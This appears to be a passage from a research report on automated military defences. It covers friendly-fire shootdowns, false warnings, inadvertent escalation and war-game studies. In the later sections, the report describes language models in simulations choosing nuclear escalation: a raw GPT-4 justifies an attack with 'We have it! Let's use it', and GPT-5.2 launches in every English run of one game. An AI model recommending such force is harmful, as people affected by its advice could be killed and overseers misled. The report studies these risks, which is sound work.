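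The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the ships that night. Several systems that should have corrected the mistake were not working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for three hours that evening. The identification equipment was faulty, which the sailors on watch did not know. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.

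Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

Investigators found that the Gettysburg captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Fogarty had used a gentler standard in 1988, judging the Vincennes captain by what his crew had told him. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy stressed a lack of joint training and cohesion. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. But Navy officers also told reporters that the fault in the identification software had affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

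Three days after the Red Sea shooting, Russian air-defence fire damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft during a Ukrainian drone attack. Russia has disclosed too little about the air-defence crew and its equipment to show what part automation played.

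Friendly fire has also been a problem in the 2026 war with Iran. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American fighters apparently lost to it. On 4 December an F-16 crashed after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Phillips (2026) in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*; the pilot ejected. That loss shows that identification is still unreliable, but it is little evidence about automated defences on ships or on the ground.

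### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars later detected no missiles, and engineers concluded that the satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

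Much of this story rests on Petrov's own recollections, and he admitted that he had not been sure. He also had no authority to launch anything. Officers and political leaders above him would have had to believe the warning and act on it, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. He did have a few minutes, and a second type of sensor that could confirm or refute the first.

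American warning systems failed too. In 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live system and appeared as a large Soviet attack. A Senate report in 1980 counted 151 false alarms in 18 months, four of which led commanders to raise the alert level of bomber or missile crews.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Deaths | Main source of error | Who or what fired | Limit that might have prevented it |
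|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 290 | Crew misreported correct data | Crew, on the captain's order | None on the machine; a check of spoken reports against the screen |
| Tornado | 2 | Criteria too broad | Crew | Criteria fitted to Iraq's missiles |
| F/A-18, Iraq | 1 | False missile track | Automatic mode, after an ambiguous order | A separate command to fire |
| South African gun | 9 | Mechanical fault | Runaway gun | A physical stop |
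| Flight 752 | 176 | Misaligned radar | Operator, without an order | A lock that only headquarters could release |
| F/A-18, Red Sea | 0 | Failed identification and data links | Crew, on the captain's decision | A protected lane for returning aircraft |

Tighter limits on the machine would probably have prevented both Patriot shootings and the gun accident. In the other three cases people made the fatal decision, and two of those are hard to fix without creating new risks. A lock controlled by headquarters would have saved flight 752, but it would leave a battery defenceless whenever its radio failed. The Defense Science Board had recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft almost 20 years before the Gettysburg fired, but an enemy missile could also fly down such a corridor.

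Patriot crews believed their computer when it was wrong, a tendency called automation bias that psychologists have also studied in experiments. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake, believing one another over a computer that was right. Telling operators to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner.

Missing communications contributed to the losses of the Tornado, flight 752 and the F/A-18 over the Red Sea. In each case, information that would have identified the aircraft existed elsewhere, but the crew that fired found the lack of a reply suspicious, or at least did not see it as a reason to wait.

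Two of the systems were also used outside the conditions they were designed for. Fogarty noted that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were meant mainly for the open ocean, while the Vincennes was fighting close to a busy airport. One of Patriot's engineers told Hawley that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little else flies. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, and its rules handled ambiguous tracks there poorly.

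### What the record cannot show

Nobody outside the armed forces can calculate how often automated defences make mistakes, because no public count of their engagements exists. The 2003 war is a partial exception, with 11 Patriot engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 52%. Even that range is valid only if the engagements were independent and typical of Patriot's use, which they were not.

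The published cases are also a skewed sample. Accidents that kill people or destroy aircraft are hard to hide, but there is seldom an inquiry when an operator rejects a false track. Counting the accidents in which a person approved the shot therefore cannot show that human approval is useless, because the count leaves out the mistakes that people caught. Most of the detailed reports come from the United States and Britain, and parts of the American ones remain secret, including the full Defense Science Board report and many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg.

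Most of these systems did not use machine learning. A trained classifier might have distinguished a Tornado from a missile, since their shapes and movements differ, but it could not have loaded the missing codes or repaired the transponder. It could also fail in new ways, and the old accidents do not show how often that would happen.

### Can organisations prevent these accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The second Patriot shooting closely fits his account. Commanders put the launchers on standby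 to allow a second check before firing, but the order to end the standby caused the launchers to fire.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" reply that some groups run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Staff in these groups stay wary, look for small errors, and deal with them before they grow.

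Hawley draws on both schools. He calls the Patriot shootings normal accidents, but also describes an Army that had done little to avoid them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. It also rotated operators out before they had mastered the job. Hawley had warned about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After 2003, the Army improved its training and accepted that the system could be wrong. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the test script.

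The record favours the high-reliability school's account of the causes, because few of the underlying faults were surprises. Exercises had exposed the poor identification equipment before the Iraq war, and the Gettysburg's had been failing for weeks. Alert organisations could have fixed both, but they may not fix such faults in practice. Twenty-one years after a Patriot crew with unreliable identification and poor data links shot down an F/A-18, the Gettysburg's crew shot down another while facing similar problems.

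Carriers, a standard example of high reliability, also have accidents. On the same deployment, the Truman collided with a merchant ship and lost two more jets. One went overboard after its brakes failed during a sharp turn to avoid a missile, and the other was lost when an arresting wire broke because an understaffed crew had not maintained it properly. One bad deployment doesn't refute the theory, and its defenders could say that the Truman had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation. But armed forces cannot count on having their best crews on watch in wartime, so a limit is weak if it works only while everyone is alert.

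## How can automated defences widen a conflict that nobody chose to widen?

None of the mistaken shootings described so far started a wider war, although the Vincennes and the Tehran battery both fired during clashes between the United States and Iran. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows wider or more violent without any leader choosing it. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which one side takes a step that it considers harmless but that the other side thinks crosses an important line. Johnson classes accidents separately but accepts that a real crisis can involve both. Automated defences could contribute to accidents and to inadvertent escalation in this narrower sense.

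### A false alarm that sets off real force

The danger of a false track depends on what armed forces have connected to the alarm. A false track does little harm if the only response is an interceptor that flies into empty sky, but far more if the alarm also prompts an attack on the apparent launch site. The Soviet satellite warning of 1983, for example, went only to people and was not connected to weapons.

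Machine learning may make such alarms harder to judge. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that software has no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers would have to train it on simulated ones, and a simulation can easily omit something like sunlight on high clouds. Commanders who trusted the software might cut the number of watch officers, or keep officers who had stopped doubting it.

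An enemy could also trigger the alarm on purpose by feeding a sensor false signals (spoofing). The victim may then blame the wrong country. Johnson describes a third party breaking into a state's nuclear command network, and the state mistaking this for its main rival's opening move. A second sensor of a different type helps against both faults and spoofing if there is time to consult it and the attacker has not deceived it too.

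### Orders that outlast their reasons

Automatic defence depends on pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance to use force in defined circumstances. The people who define those circumstances cannot foresee everything. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of guidance that soldiers can follow and machines cannot: "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A lieutenant can let a provocation pass, but an automatic gun fires whenever its criteria are met, even if events since they were set have made them inappropriate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

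Automated weapons can also keep carrying out their orders after a ceasefire if they have lost contact with their commanders. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes a hypothetical conflict in which the United States sends stealthy uncrewed submersibles to sink Chinese warships. Each side then destroys the other's communications satellites. Two weeks later the UN arranges a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received word of it sinks a cruiser. The Americans have to admit that they cannot recall the rest, and China leaves the talks. These are offensive weapons, but uncrewed boats guarding a harbour would create the same problem if they lost contact.

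The Soviet Union designed a nuclear version of pre-delegation, called Perimeter. By most accounts, Horowitz writes, the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and wait for a reply. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. On this account, the design took silence to mean that the leaders were dead, though a broken communications link would also have prevented a reply. Researchers disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

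### Error or order?

After an automated weapon fires by mistake, the other side has to decide whether anyone meant it. Leys imagines a Russian battery near the Syrian border shooting down a Turkish jet in Turkish airspace. Russia blames the targeting software, and nobody outside Russia can check whether that is true. Leys thinks this uncertainty could be useful, because having no one to blame gives the United States a reason not to fight on Turkey's behalf.

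In another of Leys's scenarios, an American drone attacks a Chinese air-defence radar, and the clash destroys both machines and their records. The resulting uncertainty makes matters worse, as each government accuses the other of starting the clash.

A claim of malfunction probably works best when both governments already want to stop. A state that attacked deliberately can make the same claim, so a suspicious opponent has good reason to discount it. Iran never accepted that the downing of flight 655 was a mistake, even though the people who shot it down could explain what they had done.

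### Less time, and more to lose by waiting

Suppose a leader believes with probability *p* that an attack is under way. If it is real, waiting costs *L*, because the leader loses forces before using them. If it is not, striking costs *W*, a needless war. Striking looks better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when:

*p* > *W* / (*L* + *W*)

The leader should be more than 90% sure before striking if a needless war is nine times as bad as the loss from waiting, and more than 75% sure if it is three times as bad.

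Even if faster weapons leave this threshold unchanged, they remove the minutes in which another sensor could show that the alarm was false. *Preventing a flash war*, an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in Pennsylvania, gives an example in which software warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land where Poland meets Lithuania. The commanders have minutes to choose among the responses the software offers, so they may simply trust it. CNAS adds that competition can push both sides into this position even if they would prefer to keep people in charge.

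Defences can make it more dangerous for an opponent to wait. If a state with 200 nuclear warheads fires them all at a rival with 40 interceptors that each work 80% of the time, the rival stops about 32 and 168 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 180 of the warheads, it can aim two interceptors at each of the remaining 20. Each warhead then has a 4% chance of getting through, so on average fewer than one does. Because the interceptors do little against a full attack but stop nearly all of a weakened reply, the other state can reasonably see them as preparation for a first strike, even if their owner sincerely regards them as defensive. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes another less safe.

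Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more dangerous risks with automation. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to speed up its warning system or delegate the launch decision in advance. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at such an early stage. The argument applies to defences that could weaken a retaliatory nuclear strike, but not to a gun that protects one ship from missiles a mile or two away.

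### When machines answer machines

Defense One (2015) described how two countries' cyber defences could set each other off if both were programmed to hack back. Each counterattack would register on the other side as a new attack. The article called the possible result a "flash war". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that systems that work well separately can still fail when they interact. Testing each country's system alone might therefore not reveal the danger, and the two countries are unlikely to test their systems together.

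In a simple model of how such an exchange could grow, each response is *k* times as strong as the act it answers. If the first act has strength 1, the *n*th response has strength *k*^*n*. With one response every ten seconds, there are twelve in two minutes. At *k* = 1.2, the twelfth is about 8.9 times as strong as the first act. At *k* = 0.8, it is about 0.07 times as strong, and the exchange has almost died out.

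The two sides may have different ratios. What matters then is their product, the growth over one full round.

| Side A's ratio | Side B's ratio | Growth per round | Strength after twelve responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Restraint by one side can end an exchange, but only if it outweighs the other side's aggression. A harmless example comes from two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Because the second program's markup outweighed the first's discount, both prices rose by about 27% a day until somebody noticed.

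People escalate in this way too. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told each person to match the force just received. The force rose by an average of 38% a turn, because people feel the force they produce as weaker than it is. In a second experiment, volunteers matched the force they received much more accurately when they used a joystick to control the force they applied.

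Machines can escalate an exchange further than people would, even if their *k* is lower, because they can respond many more times before anyone intervenes. If a leader takes a time *T* to notice the exchange and stop it, and responses come at intervals of *t*, the exchange grows by a factor of *k*^(*T*/*t*). With one response a day and *k* = 1.38, a leader who takes two days faces an act 1.9 times as strong as the first. With one response every ten seconds and *k* = 1.2, a leader who takes ten minutes would face an act more than 50,000 times as strong as the first, although in practice the supply of weapons would limit the growth.

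A cap on responses limits the strength of the exchange without ending it. If both sides refuse to go beyond three times the first act, the cap takes effect at the seventh response, and they continue at that level. Even a cap on one side helps, because an opponent with a *k* of 1.2 then never goes above 3.6 times the first act.

Barring automated defences from striking outside the zone they protect can stop each side's systems from triggering the other's. A defence may then destroy an incoming missile but may not fire at the launcher, so the opponent loses only a missile it has already fired, and its own automated systems have no new attack to respond to. The ban fails where the zones overlap. Around a disputed island, for example, each side's patrol is an intruder in the other's zone, so the ban would not stop either defence from attacking.

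A pause reduces the number of responses. If both sides stop for a minute after the sixth response, the strength at the end of two minutes is 3.0 instead of 8.9. The pause does not change *k*, so the exchange then resumes unless somebody calls it off during the pause.

The model leaves out a great deal. No single number can compare a jammed radar with a sunken ship, and leaders react more to crossed thresholds than to gradual escalation. They can also escalate several steps at once or decide not to retaliate. Nobody has published a value of *k* for a real weapon. Most of today's automatic defences shoot only at incoming threats, so they already behave much as the ban on leaving the zone would require. The model fits systems that strike back, such as armed border patrols and software that retaliates against a hacker's computers.

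### The flash crash as an analogy

Writers usually compare unintended escalation by automated defences to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The regulators' summary, published in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with a fund company that wanted to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion on a day when traders were already nervous. The company set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

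High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Prices fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

Then the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their prices steadied. Individual shares still had few buyers, because many firms' computers had separately stopped trading. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

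The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency trading the primary driver of the crash, which is a stronger claim than the regulators made. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded the same way on the three previous days. This makes the comparison with weapons more worrying, because it suggests that computers can worsen a crisis without malfunctioning.

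Regulators responded with circuit breakers that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these with a rule that blocks trades outside a moving price band, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The band works much like the cap in the model.

The analogy with markets is good on speed and feedback but poor on remedies, because an exchange can halt every trader at once and cancel trades afterwards. No one can halt two armed forces at war or undo the sinking of a ship. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recognises that no one can halt both sides, and proposes a treaty that would put a circuit breaker in every military AI system. The breaker would pause offensive action, but not surveillance, when a measure of escalation passed a threshold. That measure would be based on factors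 such as the number of combatants and the spread of the fighting. But the two sides would have to agree on the measurements during a battle and trust each other not to disable the breaker. An aggressor could also seize what it wanted while staying just below the threshold. The Center accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats in order to avoid a larger war, but few governments under attack would agree to that.

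Even with a referee, circuit breakers can backfire. China introduced one for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it had twice closed the market. The regulator said the breaker's negative effects had outweighed its positive ones, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts increased volatility. One possible reason is a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before trading stops, though economists disagree about whether this happened in China. A commander who expected an enforced pause would have a similar reason to fire before it began.

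War is easier to calm than a market in one respect. When trading firms separately paused during the flash crash of May 2010, they did damage because a market needs buyers. An armed force that unilaterally stops firing removes one source of escalation, though the enemy may keep shooting.

### How defences can calm a crisis

Automated defences can also make escalation less likely. A successful interception means fewer deaths, and so less pressure for revenge. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, and Israel replied five days later with a small strike. The reply was small partly because the United States was also urging restraint. Israel and Iran still went to war the following year.

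Losses of uncrewed systems are also easier to tolerate. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a Navy underwater drone that December. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that some 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A machine can also follow a rule to take the first hit without firing back, which would be much harder to ask of a crew.

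Governments may take more risks when their own personnel are not in danger. The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls this a moral hazard that enables escalation. Leys thinks that uncrewed patrols could make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". The overall risk of war could still rise. If such crises became three times as frequent and each was half as likely to lead to war, that risk would rise by about half.

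Horowitz and two colleagues argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation could also make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders longer to decide in a crisis. CNAS suggests that AI could make military strength easier to judge, so that fewer governments start wars by miscalculating. Horowitz now thinks the hopeful and pessimistic accounts could each be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little, after it has become reliable.

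A defence that gives its owner more time to decide lowers the owner's *L*, the loss from waiting. Its effect on the opponent depends on what it protects. Interceptors around a missile base help the base's owner wait out an alarm without weakening the opponent's ability to retaliate against cities. Interceptors that cover the cities may put that ability in doubt, which gives the opponent a stronger reason to strike first even though the owner has gained time to think.

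## What do war games show about machines and escalation?

There is no record of automated defences starting a war, so researchers study the risk with war games, in which players make decisions for the sides in an invented conflict. In some games, people command forces that include autonomous weapons. In others, the players are language models, the software behind chatbots, usually acting as national leaders. The language-model games have produced most of the numbers and headlines, but they are weaker evidence about deployed defences than the games with human players.

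### People in charge of autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an early game in which people played states whose forces used systems with different degrees of autonomy. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is risky because the other side may not notice the change, or may take it as preparation for an attack. The game was exploratory, so it can show that this kind of escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

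A second RAND study modelled equipment closer to what armies might field. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, but they were studying how well the vehicles would fight rather than whether the conflict would escalate.

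*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, is the most relevant experiment for automated defence. It gave 48 teams, with 214 national-security experts in total, a crisis near Taiwan in which small Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group. The group's commander asks to use a new AI system that links all the ships' defences and can either fire on its own or wait for a person's approval. According to the briefing, automatic fire made the system 25–30% more effective. The teams made recommendations from a list of seven rules for opening fire, which ranged from holding fire at all costs to firing on nearby Chinese boats and included automatic fire.

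The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 95–99% of the time, and told others 70–85%. They also varied how well the crew knew the system. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. It would be alarming if a system's stated accuracy generally had no effect on such choices, because a system that misjudges up to 30% of threats needs much tighter limits than one that misjudges at most 5%. But if the teams were split evenly, each side of the comparison had only about 24, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 40 percentage points but could easily have missed a smaller one.

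In the second half, every team learned that the system had fired on the boats and killed Chinese fishermen, whatever the team had recommended. This misfire was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such accidents would occur. The teams' responses depended on how China behaved afterwards.

Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams of experts in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the real experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive, ordering fire on the Chinese boats 23 percentage points more often than either of the others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI system pick targets while a person decided whether to fire. The simulated experts rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made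 no significant difference.

The study's measure of aggression is of little use for judging autonomy, because it counts both automatic fire and full human control of targeting and firing as aggressive. A team could therefore move every decision from the machine to a person without changing its score.

### Language models as national leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, removed people from the game altogether. Eight copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers scored each action by its severity:

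| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Business as usual | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models tested escalated at the start, and escalation did not decline significantly in any of them over the two weeks. Violent actions were much rarer. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and 0.20% of Llama-2-Chat's, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. But nuclear attacks made up 7% of the actions of a raw version of GPT-4, which lacked the usual training to make a chatbot helpful and safe. It once justified an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it."

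The scoring can mislead, because five acts of non-violent escalation score 60 points, the same as a nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4, although GPT-4 never used violence and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons.

Simple changes reduced escalation in a partial repeat of this game. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran each version ten times with one small model, Mistral-7B. They first lowered its temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01, and the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33. Instructing the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score to 2.76 and cut the number of nuclear actions across the ten runs from about six to none.

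These remedies may not work in real defences. A low temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which does not help if that answer is to attack. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A ship that never fired at incoming missiles would do very well on a score that only penalises escalation.

### Newer models and nuclear crises

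Newer models escalated much further in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a severity value that the models could not see. Nuclear signalling began at 125, battlefield nuclear use at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850, while all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

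At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games, and Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), published by Payne's university, King's College London, applies the same percentage to threats. Both descriptions have a basis in the paper, because both sides also engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games. But a model that only threatened a strategic strike, at 850, had also passed 450, so the share of games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon may be lower than 95%.

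Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. The opponent saw the result but didn't know it was unintended. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, partly because of the game's rules. Ground shifted towards whichever side had taken the more severe action, and a big enough lead won the game, so a concession usually meant losing ground. GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with deadlines, where its most severe action per game had a median value of 900, compared with 175 in games without them. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference.

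Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of running games, which let them repeat each question many times. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. Models recommended a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear force itself in under 2%. Picking at random would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time.

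The models' advice was also inconsistent. The researchers asked each model every question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

Answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. The nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised any model's share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. In an earlier test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models were instead most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter. The two tests used different models and different kinds of escalation, so both results could be right, but neither supports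 a general claim about which countries get the most aggressive advice.

### The same model under different rules

GPT-5.2 also took part in a third experiment in 2026, so its behaviour can be compared under different rules. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for a single move in an imaginary board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and launching won the game at once. GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run, even when its side was already winning.

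| Experiment | What the rules rewarded | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing; there was no winner | Recommended nuclear force in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Escalating further than the opponent | Reached 450 in 17% of cases |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with little time left to recover | Reached 450 in every case |
| Touchent | Launching, which won immediately | Launched in every English run |

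These results measure different things, so they are not strictly comparable. But they vary so widely that no single figure can represent the model's own tendency to escalate.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their games, AI players kept a border dispute from turning into a war, even after one side acquired new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The results may also have differed from Payne's because the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.

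Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the models' training text, which they think contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about backing down. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's training text was the same in all three experiments. The rules cannot fully explain it either. In Touchent's game, under identical rules, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was already winning, while GPT-5.2 always did when playing in English.

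Small changes in wording also affect some models. When already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93%. With the English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% of runs. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so switching to Japanese is not a general safeguard.

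*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes games played by models that most often end in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, and in which nuclear use usually stays limited. All of Payne's games, by contrast, produced a winner. This difference is another reason to look at the rules of a game before drawing conclusions about the models playing it.

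### From national leader to air-defence crew

A model playing a president is a poor proxy for an air-defence system. Payne's models chose a course of action for a whole country, while a ship's computer only checks tracks against preset criteria. None of the language-model games tested that kind of software, so they provide no error rate for it.

Giving models a fixed list of actions can also lead them to choose force, since they have to pick something even when they would have suggested something else. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, but most of the alternatives they proposed, across all types of question, resembled an option already on the list. Letting models write freely does not make them consistent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military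 Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that the written advice of all five models it tested varied far more than differences in phrasing could explain.

Most of these studies have no human players to compare with the models, so it is unclear whether recommending a nuclear option in 23% of answers is more aggressive than what military officers would do with the same five choices. Lamparth and colleagues included human players, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

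Models may also treat the exercise as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in a board game might still refuse to recommend a real attack. Models can repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Human players also know they are in a game, and League and Dawson think games push people towards action.

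These objections carry less weight when the model is an adviser. Elbaum and Panter say that the US government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. They imagine an officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Jensen and colleagues tested something much closer to this than to firing a ship's gun.

A language model's advice could affect an automated defence even if the model were not connected to it. If an officer asked a model to draft the criteria for automatic fire and approved a draft that was slightly too broad, the system would apply the mistake to every track it detected. An officer could also ask the same question repeatedly and pick the answer that suits, because a model's advice can vary each time. If a model has a 20% chance of recommending force in a particular case, an officer who asks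 five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Whether officers would do this is unknown, because none of these experiments measured how a model's advice changed a person's decision.

### A more informative test

League and Dawson propose finding the cause of the escalation first. They would run one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the model is given a goal or sets its own, and whether it chooses moves from a menu or writes its own. The experiment would be cheap and would show whether the earlier results came mainly from how the games were set up.

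A test of deployed defences would need trained crews and the actual control software. Researchers could randomly assign crews to approve each shot, to supervise automatic fire, or to supervise it after a language model had advised on the operating limits. All crews would face the same recorded tracks, including airliners, decoys and friendly aircraft with broken transponders. Researchers would count wrong engagements and missed attacks, record every change to the limits, and measure how long crews took to stop firing after a mistake.

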